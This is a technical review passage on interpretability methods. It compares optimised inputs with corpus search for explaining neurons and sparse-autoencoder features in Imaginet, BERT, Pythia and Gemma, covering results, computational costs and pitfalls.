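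Optimising the input gave unpredictable results. One successful run raised a neuron's activation from 0.0436 to 0.0570 but turned the sentence into gibberish, and other runs ended with lower activation than they started with. Changing a single word worked more often than changing the whole sentence, though not reliably. The evidence consists of individual runs, with no success rates reported.

They suggest two explanations. The first is that annealing can eliminate the best word before the ascent finishes. In one run, they tried every word in the vocabulary at a single position and found that "hands" activated the neuron most. The ascent had given "hands" a very low weight. As the temperature fell, the choice narrowed to three word fragments, "##pile", "##gas" and "##gles", none of which activated the neuron much.

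Suppose that word A gives an activation of 0.6 on its own, while B and C give 0.2 each but 0.8 as an equal blend. Gradient ascent moves towards the blend, and the weight of A shrinks. When the falling temperature forces the input to become a single word, only B and C have enough weight to be chosen, so the activation drops to 0.2.

The other explanation is that some neurons respond to one word but not to its neighbours in the embedding space. The word "for" strongly activated one neuron, but none of the words with the most similar embeddings would have made the top thirty. A gradient contains only local information, so if the ascent starts some distance from "for", the gradient may not point towards it.

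Bäuerle and Wexler then used the method to reconstruct a sentence from the activations of a whole layer. They started from a random sentence of the same length and minimised the difference between its activations and those of the original. This worked comparably well, especially for early layers, where the procedure recovered more of the original words, and they concluded that the approach had no major conceptual flaw. However, a whole layer is a much more informative target than a single neuron, because almost any wrong word changes some of the layer's activations. The test shows that gradients can pass through the relaxation and recover real words, but finding the best input for a single neuron remains a harder problem.

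### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

Thompson and colleagues avoided blends altogether. In their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), every candidate consists of real tokens, and gradients serve only to suggest which token to try next. They built it on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues had published in 2023 for finding prompts that get past a language model's safety training. GCG maximises its target alone and usually produces gibberish. EPO adds a penalty for unnatural text:

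L_λ(t) = f(t) − (λ/n) Σ H(m(t_≤i), t_(i+1)), with i from 0 to n − 1

Here t is a prompt of n tokens, f(t) is the neuron's activation, and m(t_≤i) is a language model's prediction after the first i tokens. H is the cross-entropy between that prediction and the next token, i.e. the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Its average over the prompt measures how surprising the text is to the model. The weight λ sets how much activation the researcher will give up for more natural text.

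Two prompts that EPO found for the "example" neuron illustrate this. One ends in "frequency, so for example" and has an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48. The other ends in a jumble of symbols followed by "example," and has an activation of 10.16 and a cross-entropy of 8.16. With λ at 0.1, the jumble wins by 9.34 to 6.99. With λ at 1, the readable prompt wins by 3.86 to 2.00. The order flips at about 0.6, but the flipping point differs between neurons, so no single weight suits them all. EPO therefore uses several at once. In the experiments on Pythia, the loop ran as follows:

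1. Start with eight prompts of 12 random tokens, and choose eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10.
2. For each prompt, compute the gradient of the objective with respect to its one-hot vectors. This gives a number for every vocabulary token at every position. Keep the 512 most promising tokens for each position.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt, and in each copy replace one token with a random choice from the list for its position.
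4. Run all 256 copies through the model to get their true activations and cross-entropies. For each value of λ, keep the copy with the highest L_λ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the loop has run 300 times.

The gradient in step 2 is the same kind that Poerner and colleagues followed in their second version. To a first approximation, replacing token a with token b changes the objective by the difference between their gradient entries. The approximation can be poor because swapping words moves the one-hot vector a large distance. Step 4 catches these errors by testing each copy directly. No token is permanently ruled out, so a word like "hands" can still enter late in the search.

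If one copy is the best for several values of λ, it takes all of those places. Requiring eight different winners worked much worse. The result approximates the Pareto frontier, the set of prompts for which no other prompt found has both a higher activation and a lower cross-entropy. The researcher can choose between readable and extreme prompts after the run.

Comparing prompts along the frontier can also show which tokens matter for a neuron's activation. For one neuron in layer 12, the most natural prompt was "KESTON has not escaped entirely un", and the most extreme was "WEabINGTON ration per-It hardware not escaped entirely un", which keeps the same ending after an unreadable opening. To check this more directly, Thompson and colleagues took finished prompts, tried 32 replacements at each position, and recorded how far the activation fell. For a neuron in layer 2, only tokens near the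 end of the prompt mattered, while neurons in layers 12 and 17 also depended on earlier ones.

EPO often gets stuck, so every 30 rounds the program picks a random λ, keeps only the best prompt for that λ and rebuilds the population from that prompt. The highest activation still ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 runs on the "example" neuron from different random starts, so a single disappointing run is little evidence about a neuron. Thompson and colleagues attribute part of the problem to changing one token at a time. If an important word consists of two tokens, replacing either one alone produces a non-word, and the search may never find a replacement that requires changing both.

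### Methods since 2024

Most later work searches for inputs that activate the features of sparse autoencoders rather than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero at any given token. Researchers hope that each number, or feature, stands for a single concept, whereas a neuron often responds to several unrelated ones. Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Prompt Optimization for SAE Feature Visualization*, applied EPO to such features in Gemma 2 2B, a small transformer from Google. Cardoso and colleagues describe the resulting prompts as moderately interpretable.

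Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, tried to help EPO make several changes at once, using two variants. In EPO-Assist, the language model GPT-4o reads the current prompts every 50 rounds and proposes more natural versions, which go back into the search. Every 15 rounds, EPO-Inpainting freezes the quarter of the tokens that activate the feature most, along with a random selection of the others. A model that can fill gaps using the text on both sides then replaces the remaining tokens.

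Graham and colleagues compared the methods on 205 features, counting only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, roughly the range of human text. EPO-Inpainting reached a higher activation than plain EPO on 60% of the features and a lower one on 37%. For EPO-Assist the figures were 57% and 38%. The gains are modest and depend on cross-entropy as a measure of fluency. On a subset of examples it correlated closely with human ratings (0.94), but very low values often mean that a prompt repeats the same word. They also acknowledge that generic sentences score better on this measure and that the scores depend on the model used to compute them.

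ADAPT, the method of Cardoso and colleagues, starts the search differently, with a beam search that extends many short prompts with tokens that are likely under the language model and keeps the prompts with the highest activation. Because a feature may depend on an earlier word, it also inserts tokens in the middle. The main loop then alternates at random between replacements based on the gradient and replacements based on the language model's predictions. Three groups of prompts develop separately so that one early successful prompt does not take over the whole population.

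ADAPT beat GCG on 70.4% of 486 Gemma 2 2B features and EPO on 78.6%. GCG beat EPO on 63.2%, which seems to contradict ContextBench, where EPO beat GCG on 92.4%. But the two comparisons used different criteria. In ContextBench, Graham and colleagues excluded prompts outside their fluency range, which removed most of GCG's output, whereas Cardoso and colleagues compared raw activations. Cardoso and colleagues also let GCG optimise six independent prompts and report the best, while EPO spread its six prompts across different degrees of fluency.

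Cardoso and colleagues also tested how informative the gradients are. They took prompts from earlier GCG runs, tried replacements from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest, and noted which ones raised the activation. Successful replacements were almost as common near the bottom of the list as near the top, although the largest gains came disproportionately from the top. The gradient also ranked punctuation and formatting tokens too low. These results support testing every candidate, as EPO does, and help to explain why following the gradient alone worked so badly on BERT.

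Their most surprising result is that adding a cross-entropy penalty to GCG, which is meant to make prompts more fluent, did not significantly change how raters scored the prompts. Three raters, one of them an author, scored prompts for 60 features from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the corpus examples). Prompts with higher activations did get better scores (correlation 0.645). But the raters saw an explanation of each feature and its top corpus examples next to the prompts, so they were judging whether a prompt fitted a known pattern. That is easier than discovering the pattern from the prompt, and fluency might matter more for discovery.

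The same optimiser can target two features at once. For a feature that responds to the Marvel films and another that responds to magnets, ADAPT produced a prompt containing "Stark magnet", after the Marvel character Tony Stark. This cannot work for some pairs, for instance when each feature responds only to a different word at the final position.

Token replacement has largely displaced the relaxations for this purpose. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) uses it to find prompts for a model's personas, on the grounds that optimised embeddings end up too far from real text when converted to the nearest tokens. *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (2025) still uses a relaxed distribution over words, but to optimise a feature's label instead of its input. A language model uses the label to predict where the feature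 will be active, and gradient descent improves the label until the predictions fit. An extra term discourages the distribution from spreading over many tokens, much as a falling temperature would. In proof-of-concept experiments, the method found single-token labels for features that detect animals, mammals, Chinese text and numbers.

### Optimised inputs for recurrent networks

Recurrent networks have played little part in this later work. Besides Imaginet, an early example comes from genetics. In *Deep Motif Dashboard*, Lanchantin, Singh and colleagues (2016) trained networks to recognise stretches of DNA to which a given protein binds. They then used gradients to find the sequence of the letters A, C, G and T that maximised the output score for "binding site", rather than the activation of a hidden neuron. They compared a convolutional network, which looks for short local patterns, with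 an LSTM that reads in both directions and a hybrid of the two.

The convolutional network often gave short patterns similar to the ones biologists already knew, while the patterns from the recurrent networks were less clear. For 57 proteins with a known pattern, the optimised input matched a known pattern 19 times for the convolutional network, 11 times for the LSTM and 13 times for the hybrid. The LSTM was also the least accurate classifier, so it may have learned the patterns less well. But the hybrid was the most accurate and still gave fewer matches than the convolutional network, which suggests that recurrence itself makes the optimised input harder to read.

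Part of the difficulty with words does not arise with DNA, which has only four letters. A blend of 60% A and 40% G is meaningful, unlike a blend of "dog" and "runs", because biologists already describe binding sites by the frequency of each letter at each position.

EPO does not require a transformer. It needs an activation that is differentiable with respect to the one-hot vectors, which a GRU provides, and a language model that splits text into the same tokens. Imaginet has both. Its textual pathway could supply the cross-entropy, even for neurons in the visual pathway, but only text resembling a caption would score as fluent.

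The weights λ would need adjusting for hidden units. Thompson and colleagues chose theirs for activations on about the same scale as cross-entropy, but a tanh unit's activation can rise by at most 2, from −1 to 1. The two prompts for the "example" neuron differ by 4.68 in cross-entropy. With λ at 1, no rise in a hidden unit's activation could offset that difference, and the search would return ordinary captions.

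## Which method finds stronger inputs, and at what cost

The most direct comparison on a recurrent text model is Poerner and colleagues' 2018 experiment with Imaginet. Gradient ascent with the Gumbel-softmax found stronger inputs than corpus search in both pathways, for output units and for groups of hidden units. How much this matters depends on what the scores mean and how many neurons a researcher wants to study.

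### The test on Imaginet

Each method's score was the neuron's activation on the real words the method ended with, so an optimiser got no credit for a vector or a blend that matched no word.

Poerner and colleagues targeted the 160 output units one at a time, as well as the groups of hidden units. They formed the groups by hierarchical clustering, which starts with single units and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. Units were close if their activations correlated strongly over n-grams from the corpus. The distance between two groups was the distance between their two least similar members, which keeps out units that correlate with only some of a group's members. Real text that activates one member of a group therefore tends to activate the others too, which makes the comparison fair to corpus search.

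The three simpler versions of gradient ascent were not competitive with corpus search, but the Gumbel-softmax version beat corpus search in all four comparisons. For output units, paired t-tests gave t = −23.5 in the visual pathway and −33.6 in the textual pathway. For groups of hidden units, the values were −14.1 in the visual pathway and −21.7 in the textual pathway. All four had p < 0.001. The values are negative because the tests subtract the optimised input's activation from the corpus passage's. The t values and the hidden-layer test appear only in the longer version of Poerner and colleagues' paper. The printed workshop version covers only the output units.

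A paired t-test takes the difference d between the two methods for each neuron and computes

t = mean(d) / (s / √n)

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of neurons. A large t can come from a big advantage or from a small but very consistent one. If each output test covered 160 neurons, a t of −23.5 means that the average advantage was 23.5/√160, or about 1.9 standard deviations. For −33.6 it was about 2.7. If the advantages followed a normal distribution, corpus search would have won for only about 3% of the visual units and less than 1% of the textual ones. If the 160 neurons were split between the pathways, the advantage was more consistent still. But all these neurons belong to one trained network, so the tests give little evidence about how the methods would compare on another.

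The published examples show the size of the advantage more clearly. Each row below shows each method's best five-word input and its score. The last column is the increase from the first score to the second. Several misspellings come from the model's vocabulary.

| Output unit | Corpus search | Score | Gumbel-softmax | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual, no. 315 | pizza a sandwich and appetizers | 48.44 | fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas | 64.46 | 33% |
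| Visual, no. 657 | fighter jet flying in formation | 31.25 | propelleor phrases jetliners treetops flight | 37.82 | 21% |
| Visual, no. 1006 | goalie outfit throwing a ball | 65.00 | footplate goalie pitchers racecourse bat | 75.30 | 16% |
| Textual, "umbrella" | a woman sitting under an | 13.28 | campbell lawn raincoat under an | 17.54 | 32% |
| Textual, "race" | finish line at a horse | 9.45 | horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they | 13.32 | 41% |
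| Textual, "windshield" | the view through a car | 10.42 | logging jeep watch through cracked | 14.87 | 43% |
| Textual, "left" | a giraffe looks to its | 10.64 | fest stares stares to their | 13.22 | 24% |

The gains range from about 16% to 43% and average 30%. The seven published examples may not be typical of the 160, but the t-tests make it unlikely that only a few units show the advantage.

Percentage gains also need care in the textual pathway, because its scores have no natural zero. The softmax that turns the scores into probabilities depends only on the differences between them, so adding 10 to every word's score would leave the model's predictions unchanged but shrink the "umbrella" gain from 32% to 18%.

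The difference between two scores is more meaningful. A rise of 4.26 in the score for "umbrella" multiplies its odds against any other word by e^4.26, or about 71, if the other word's score stays the same. But a different input changes the other words' scores too. If "campbell lawn raincoat under an" also raises the score for "awning" by 5, the odds of "umbrella" against "awning" fall even though the score for "umbrella" rises. The optimised string is therefore the stronger input for the output unit, but it may not raise the probability that the model assigns to "umbrella" as the next word.

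### What a higher score establishes

A perfect optimiser would always find an input that activates a neuron at least as strongly as the best corpus passage, because corpus passages are word strings too. Its input would be stronger, even in a network with random weights, unless the corpus contained the best possible string.

The result is still informative because real optimisers are imperfect. Three of the four versions lost to corpus search on Imaginet, and on BERT the Gumbel-softmax sometimes ended below the activation of its starting sentence. The Gumbel-softmax's win on Imaginet shows that it reached a high enough activation, and kept enough of the gain after conversion into words, to beat the best of several million real passages. This is a finding about the optimiser, and it does not show that "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas" describes visual unit 315 better than "pizza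 a sandwich and appetizers" does.

Poerner and colleagues explicitly assume that a higher activation means a better representation. This is plausible for a neuron that detects one thing, since a purer example should activate it more strongly, but less plausible if the extra activation comes from a combination of words that the network never receives in use. Activation scores cannot distinguish these cases. To find out whether the stronger input is also more useful, researchers have to test whether people who see it can predict the neuron's behaviour.

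The comparison also depends on the size of the corpus, since more text can only raise the best score that corpus search finds. In a simple model, that score rises slowly. At ten words per caption, the training captions contain about 3.4 million five-word windows. If a neuron's activations over these windows follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero, the highest should lie about 5.0 standard deviations above the mean. Ten times as many captions would raise it to about 5.4, a gain of only 8%. Matching the optimiser's average gain of 30% would mean reaching 6.5, which requires roughly 7,000 times as much text, or about four billion captions.

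Real activations won't follow a normal distribution exactly, especially at the extremes. But the best score in a corpus generally grows slowly with the corpus's size, because a new passage has to beat all the earlier ones to raise it. This slow growth also makes corpus search useful when computing time is short. Searching a tenth of the captions lowers the expected best value from 5.0 to about 4.5, so a researcher does 90% less work and loses about 9% of the activation.

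### A film-review model and single words

A second comparison in a recurrent model comes from a master's dissertation, *An Integrative Approach to Visualizing Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lopes, 2020). Lopes trained a two-layer LSTM, with 256 units per layer, to label IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. It labelled 84.64% of the test reviews correctly.

Lopes's gradient ascent optimised a single word embedding of 100 numbers. Each number started at a random value within its range in the vocabulary. The program moved the vector along the gradient until the activation changed by less than a millionth per step, which took under 1,000 steps on average. Lopes describes the target both as the activation of an LSTM cell and as the network's output. The final vector reportedly made the network 98% confident of a positive review. Since the vector was not a word, Lopes listed the ten words whose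 embeddings had the highest cosine similarity to it.

Four of the ten words were ratings of the kind that end a review. One was "3/10", which is odd in a list meant to characterise the most positive input. Lopes attributes this to the cosine, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Good and bad ratings occur in similar contexts and so have similar embeddings. The optimised vector was near the ratings in general, but a word on the list may push the network towards a negative prediction. Running the ten words through the network would have exposed the problem, because "3/10" should score far lower than a good rating.

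Lopes compared gradient ascent with what the dissertation calls "corpus search". This method runs each of the 25,000 words in the vocabulary through the network on its own and keeps the words with the highest activations. Unlike the usual corpus search, it uses no sentences from the reviews. The top words were again ratings. In a shorter account of the work, Lopes concludes that the methods give the same results but that gradient ascent needs significantly less computation.

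The agreement supports the idea that ratings strongly affect this network. However, it is little evidence of how gradient ascent compares with a search of real text, where an activation also depends on the words before it. For one-word inputs, trying the whole vocabulary is more reliable than gradient ascent. It tests every possible input, so it cannot get stuck at a local maximum, and it needs no nearest-word step that might turn a positive vector into "3/10".

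The saving is also smaller than the 25-fold difference between 1,000 steps and 25,000 words. Each gradient step needs a forward pass to compute the activation and a backward pass to compute the gradient, and as a rule of thumb the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward one. A thousand steps therefore take about as much computation as running 3,000 words, roughly an eighth of what the vocabulary search needs for one target. But the vocabulary search can record all 512 hidden units in one run, while gradient ascent has to start again for each, so the vocabulary search takes less computation in total once there are nine or more targets.

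Corpus search may also finish sooner, even for one target. A graphics processor can process thousands of separate words at the same time, but each gradient step has to wait for the one before.

Exhaustive search soon becomes impossible as inputs get longer. A vocabulary of 25,000 words gives 625 million pairs and about 10^22 five-word strings. Gradient ascent scales better because it adjusts only 200 numbers for a pair and 500 for five words. Searching a real corpus also avoids the problem, because the computation it needs depends on the amount of text and not on the number of possible strings.

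### Larger models and the price of fluency

The other quantitative comparisons come from transformers, where researchers have used larger corpora and better optimisers. Thompson and colleagues compared EPO with real text for two neurons of Pythia-12B. For each neuron, they took the 64 strongest examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile, the model's training text. EPO reached higher activations for both neurons.

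For the "example" neuron, EPO produced higher activations than real text even with fairly natural prompts. At a cross-entropy of about 4, its prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 higher than real text did. The average cross-entropy of 12-token passages from the Pile is 3.7. For the other neuron, in layer 3, the best real passage had an activation of 4.6 and a cross-entropy of 4.3. EPO exceeded that activation, but its prompts still didn't make clear what the neuron responds to. They contained component-related words such as "nodal" and "subsystem", list numbers such as "1:", and the word "depending".

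Thompson and colleagues then ran a broader test with random directions instead of neurons. At each point in the text, Pythia passes its state from layer to layer as a vector of 5,120 numbers. They chose 50 random directions at each of seven layers and looked for inputs that aligned this vector with each direction. They compared EPO with the best passages from 100 million tokens of the Pile and with 1,024 prompts made of random tokens. Some directions are much easier to align with than others, so they measured every result in standard deviations above the average random prompt.

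EPO's prompts activated these directions more strongly than real text did when there was no limit on how unnatural they could be, but the extra strength came from strings that people would hardly ever write. When Thompson and colleagues allowed only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, real text scored slightly higher, though the results were broadly similar. They chose this limit because it is about two standard deviations above the Pile's average, which makes it a generous definition of normal text.

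The two results are not directly comparable. The plots for the "example" neuron combine 60 runs of EPO, which is a lot of effort for one neuron. Two neurons are also a small sample compared with 350 directions, and a network may respond to individual neurons in a more organised way than to directions chosen at random.

Graham and colleagues found a much clearer advantage for optimisation on sparse-autoencoder features. Among prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, plain EPO beat the best corpus example on 95.1% of features, EPO-Inpainting did so on 96.9%, and GCG, which has no fluency penalty, did so on 68.8%.

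The looser limit on cross-entropy is one likely reason the results differ from those for Pythia. A cross-entropy of 6 means that the language model gave the tokens a geometric mean probability of about 1 in 400, while 9 means about 1 in 8,100. The comparison is rough because the models and text lengths differ, but a prompt near the limit of 9 would have failed the Pythia test by a wide margin. The targets also matter, since researchers train sparse autoencoders to find meaningful directions, whereas a random direction probably mixes many things.

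Graham and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a description of each feature and its best corpus examples, and asked for a prompt that would activate the feature strongly. GPT-4o beat the best corpus example on only 17.3% of features. Knowing a feature's apparent theme is therefore not enough to write a stronger input, and the optimisers must have found details that the examples and descriptions didn't make clear.

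The gradient itself may not be essential. Cardoso and colleagues also tested BEAST, a beam search that builds prompts from the language model's own predictions and uses no gradients. It beat GCG on 43.6% of features and EPO on 50.2%. In the late layers, its average activation was slightly higher than GCG's. Much of the advantage over corpus search seems to come from testing many new strings, whichever method proposes them.

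Cardoso and colleagues also describe a case in which optimisation can easily do worse than corpus search. Some features respond to only one token in the vocabulary, so finding it is a "needle-in-a-haystack" problem. An optimiser may get no useful signal until it happens to try that token. Corpus search only needs the token to occur somewhere in the text.

#### How much the result depends on luck

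Unlike corpus search, an optimiser can give a different result on every run. Across the 60 runs on the "example" neuron, the best activation from fairly natural prompts (those with a cross-entropy below 5) ranged from 0 to 8.6. A researcher who did only one run could therefore conclude that no natural text activates this neuron, although ordinary phrases such as "for example" do.

A better starting point helps only a little. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from each of two prompts, one written by a language model and one made of random tokens. The language model's prompt led to the higher activation in 62% of comparisons. But even from the same prompt, the best and worst runs typically differed by 20% of the feature's highest activation in the corpus. That is two thirds of the average gain in the Imaginet examples, so on a target this variable, a single run could barely beat corpus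 search even if another run would clearly beat it.

The usual remedy is to run the optimiser several times and keep the best result. If 30% of runs reach a high peak, the chance that all k runs miss is 0.7^k. Nine runs are enough to bring that chance below 5%, but they take nine times as much compute as one.

### The cost per neuron

Thompson and colleagues point out that a pass through a corpus takes a fixed amount of computation regardless of the number of neurons, whereas the computation needed for optimisation grows in proportion to that number.

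A convenient unit is the work of running the network forward over one token. If the corpus has n tokens and optimising one neuron takes as much work as running c tokens, the two methods cost the same for

m = n / c

neurons. With fewer, optimisation is cheaper, and with more, corpus search is.

For Imaginet, suppose that each of the 566,435 captions has ten words and an end marker, for a total of about 6.2 million tokens. Suppose also that gradient ascent takes 1,000 steps on a five-word input, and that a forward and backward pass together use as much compute as three forward passes. Optimising an input for one neuron then uses as much compute as a forward pass over 1,000 × 5 × 3 = 15,000 tokens. At one run per neuron, gradient ascent on about 415 neurons would use as much compute as one pass through the captions. It would use about 40% as much for 160 neurons, and nearly five times as much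 for all 2,048 hidden units of the two pathways.

The result is sensitive to these assumptions. To compare five-word inputs fairly, corpus search should run each window separately, starting from an empty hidden state. A ten-word caption has six such windows, so the search processes about 17 million tokens and the break-even point rises to about 1,130 neurons. Running the optimiser repeatedly lowers the break-even point.

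EPO on Pythia-12B needs more computation per neuron because it tests many candidates. Each of its 300 rounds runs 256 prompts of 12 tokens, which comes to 921,600 tokens. Computing gradients for the eight prompts in each round adds the equivalent of about 86,000 tokens, bringing the total to about a million.

| Case | Tokens to search | Token-equivalents per neuron | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
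| Lopes's LSTM, single words | 25,000 | 3,000 | about 8 neurons |
| Imaginet, one run | 6.2 million | 15,000 | about 415 neurons |
| Imaginet, ten runs | 6.2 million | 150,000 | about 42 neurons |
| Pythia-12B, one run | 500 million | 1 million | about 500 neurons |
| Pythia-12B, 60 runs | 500 million | 60 million | about 8 neurons |

In the test with random directions, corpus search needed less computation than EPO would have, even with only one EPO run per direction. A single pass through 100 million tokens covered all 350 directions, while 350 runs of EPO would process about 350 million token-equivalents.

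One EPO run on Pythia took Thompson and colleagues about 200 seconds on a single graphics processor, which is little time for one neuron. At this rate, the 60 runs on the "example" neuron would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, and one run for each of the 5,120 coordinates of a single layer's state would take about 12 days. If the same processor read text at the speed that EPO's token count implies, it would get through 500 million tokens in about 28 hours, and could record activations in every layer at the same time. Cardoso and colleagues' runs took about 80 seconds each on the much smaller Gemma model, but each sparse autoencoder there has around 16,000 features, so covering one layer would take about 15 days.

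Imaginet is so small that computing time is unlikely to decide between the two methods, and the researcher will spend far longer reading the results than producing them. The hidden layers of its two pathways need about 12.6 million multiplications per token, or about 8 × 10^13 for the whole set of captions. A graphics processor that does 10^13 additions and multiplications a second would need about 16 seconds for them. Even at a tenth of that speed, the corpus search would finish in under three minutes. Gradient ascent for all 2,048 hidden units would take perhaps a quarter of an hour if the program handled many units at once.

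One pass over the corpus can cover several targets, but only if the researcher chooses them beforehand. Cardoso and colleagues point out that the computation becomes prohibitive for more complex targets, such as circuits or combinations of features, which may each need their own pass. Storing the hidden states avoids some of these passes. For the 6.2 million caption tokens and Imaginet's 2,048 hidden units, this takes about 51 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and the average activation of any new group of units is then quick to compute. For Pythia, a single layer's states over 500 million tokens would fill about 5 terabytes even at two bytes per number. If a researcher picks a new target in a model of that size, a few optimisation runs take much less computation than another pass.

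The break-even figures also assume that both methods find equally strong inputs. Under the normal model, corpus search would need about 45 billion caption tokens to match the optimiser's 30% gain on Imaginet. Gradient ascent uses 15,000 token-equivalents per neuron, so the two methods would then break even at about three million neurons, far more than Imaginet has. Gradient ascent therefore needs much less compute to find the highest possible activations in a network of this kind. However, 6.2 million tokens of text already provide a strong natural-language example for every neuron, and the Pythia results suggest that an optimiser restricted to natural text may do little better.

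## Whether a corpus shows only part of what a neuron does

Corpus search can find passages that strongly activate a neuron and still give a wrong idea of what the neuron responds to. Poerner and colleagues give two reasons. First, almost every sentence in a corpus is grammatical. If all the top contexts share a construction, the neuron may depend on that construction, or it may respond to a single word that people nearly always use in it. Only ungrammatical text could separate the two. Second, some themes rarely occur together. A neuron may respond to both food and sport, but few captions mention both, so its top passage is likely to show only one.

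The textual unit for outdoor objects that Kádár and colleagues examined shows how the problem with grammar could arise. Captions often mention outdoor things after a preposition and a determiner, as in "around a dirt", so the unit may respond to words like "dirt" wherever they appear. Running "around a dirt" and "a around dirt" through the network would help to show whether it does. Their mutual-information comparison is less open to this objection because both pathways received the same captions, so a lack of ungrammatical text cannot by itself explain why the textual units were more closely tied to grammar than the visual ones.

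### Horses and motorcycles

Poerner and colleagues give an example of a theme that corpus search misses. In the textual pathway, one output unit scores "race" as the next word. Its best corpus passage is "finish line at a horse", which stops just where "race" would follow. The optimised input is "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they". Poerner and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to both horse racing and motorcycle racing, and that corpus search shows only horse racing.

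The conclusion is plausible, but the example is weak evidence against corpus search because it uses only the best passage. A list of the top 20 might well include motorcycles. Kádár and colleagues' lists from similar captions contain "a dirt track" and "stunt jump in", so motor sports are probably not missing from the corpus. A list can show two themes even if they never appear in the same caption, as long as each produces a high enough activation on its own.

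A longer list can still miss a theme whose captions score slightly lower. Suppose 200 captions about horse racing score between 8.0 and 9.45, and the best caption about motorcycles scores 7.9. The top 20 would contain only horse-racing captions, although the motorcycle caption is within 1.6 points of the highest score. Removing near-duplicates would help only if it removed nearly all the horse-racing captions.

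The optimised string scores 13.32, but this total does not show how much "motocycles" contributes, and the word could be left over from an earlier stage of the optimisation. A researcher could check by replacing it with an unrelated word. An even simpler test is to change the real passage to "finish line at a motorcycle" and compare the scores. This needs no optimiser, but the researcher has to think of motorcycles first, and the optimised string is a useful source of such ideas.

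### Function words in the image pathway

Poerner and colleagues also compared how often function words, such as "a", "in" and "under", appear in the two kinds of input. Their three published corpus passages for visual output units contain four function words among fifteen words, while the three optimised strings contain none. The researchers infer that the visual pathway responds to content words but not function words, and that the corpus passages do not show this because people cannot write normal captions without function words.

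An optimised string has only five positions, and gradient ascent fills each with the word that raises the unit's activation most. If any food word adds 10 to the activation and "with" adds 2, five food words give 50, while four food words and "with" give 42. The optimiser therefore leaves out "with" even though the unit responds to it. It would also leave out a function word that lowered the activation, though that word has an effect too. A function word's absence shows only that other words raise the activation more.

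The presence of a function word is better evidence, because the optimiser selected it from the whole vocabulary. Six of the twenty words in the four optimised strings for the textual pathway are function words, including "under an" before "umbrella" and "to their" before "left". The optimiser could produce ungrammatical text, so these pairs do not appear merely because the corpus is grammatical. Poerner and colleagues take them as support for Kádár and colleagues' view that the textual pathway has learned some syntax. But the rest of each string is gibberish, so the strings show sensitivity to the last word or two, not to the grammar of a whole sentence.

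#### Deleting words from real captions

Kádár and colleagues had already measured the importance of function words more directly. They removed one word at a time from a real caption and compared the final hidden states with and without it:

omission(i, S) = 1 − cos(h_end(S), h_end(S without word i))

For example, the score of "black" in "the black dog is running" depends on how far the final state moves when the network reads "the dog is running" instead. A score of 0 means the two states point in the same direction.

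In the visual pathway, the scores were high mostly for nouns, lower for adjectives, lower still for verbs, and low for function words. In the textual pathway, the differences between word classes were smaller, and removing most kinds of word had some effect. The textual pathway was more sensitive than the visual one to prepositions, determiners and particles. In one example, the visual pathway retrieved a picture of a pizza on a plate when the caption included "pizza", but when the word was removed, the closest match was a dining table with dishes that looked like salad.

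A statistical model that used only the identity of the word explained just 48% of the variance in the visual pathway's scores and 38% in the textual pathway's. Some nouns had high scores as the subject of a sentence but low scores as the second item in a pair, as "baby" is in "a cow and its baby eating grass". The visual pathway therefore makes some use of grammatical roles, even if single function words have little effect.

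These results agree with Poerner and colleagues about the general tendency, but "ignores" is too strong. The omission scores are low but not zero, and they describe all 1,024 hidden units together, so a few units can respond strongly to a function word without changing the direction of the whole vector much. Kádár and colleagues found visual units of this kind. The top contexts of one unit end in "and" or "or", and those of another end in "is" or "are". A third has contexts such as "several bunches of" and "in front of", and a fourth is active for "next to a" and "next to an".

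These findings also concern different neurons. Poerner and colleagues' strings maximise output units, each of which is a weighted sum of the final hidden state. If removing "with" barely changes that state, most output units will barely change either, but one whose weights match the change could still move noticeably. A researcher can measure the effect on a particular unit by comparing its activation on a real caption with and without the word. Repeating this over a few hundred captions would show the average effect and how much it varies.

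### One neuron in four corpora

The most thorough test of whether top passages depend on the corpus used BERT, a transformer. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched four corpora with 624,712 sentences in total: questions from Quora, two collections from Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. For each sentence, they used the 768 numbers that BERT's final layer computes at a special marker before the first word.

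The top sentences for neuron 221 differed between corpora. Among the Quora questions, they were about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia collections, they were about events and began with a date. In the novels, they described people taking out objects, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who searched only one of these corpora could have named the neuron confidently, but the name would have depended on the corpus.

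To find out how common this is, they showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, some contained the top sentences for a random direction (a random weighted mixture of all the neurons), and the rest contained random sentences from a corpus. Two annotators judged each set without knowing which kind it was.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
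|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Patterns were much more common in the top sentences than in random sentences, but each neuron had on average 2.5 different patterns across the four corpora. Patterns were just as common for random directions as for neurons, so finding a pattern is no evidence that the network uses that particular neuron to represent a concept.

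Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. First, the corpora occupy different regions of BERT's vector space, so the sentences furthest in a given direction differ from one corpus to the next. Second, sentences with similar content lie close together within each region. If one sentence about a song scores highly, its neighbours probably do too, and the top ten look as though the neuron responds to songs. Third, people are good at seeing patterns. One annotator found a pattern in about 56% of the sets of sentences, while another found an average of 1.6 per set.

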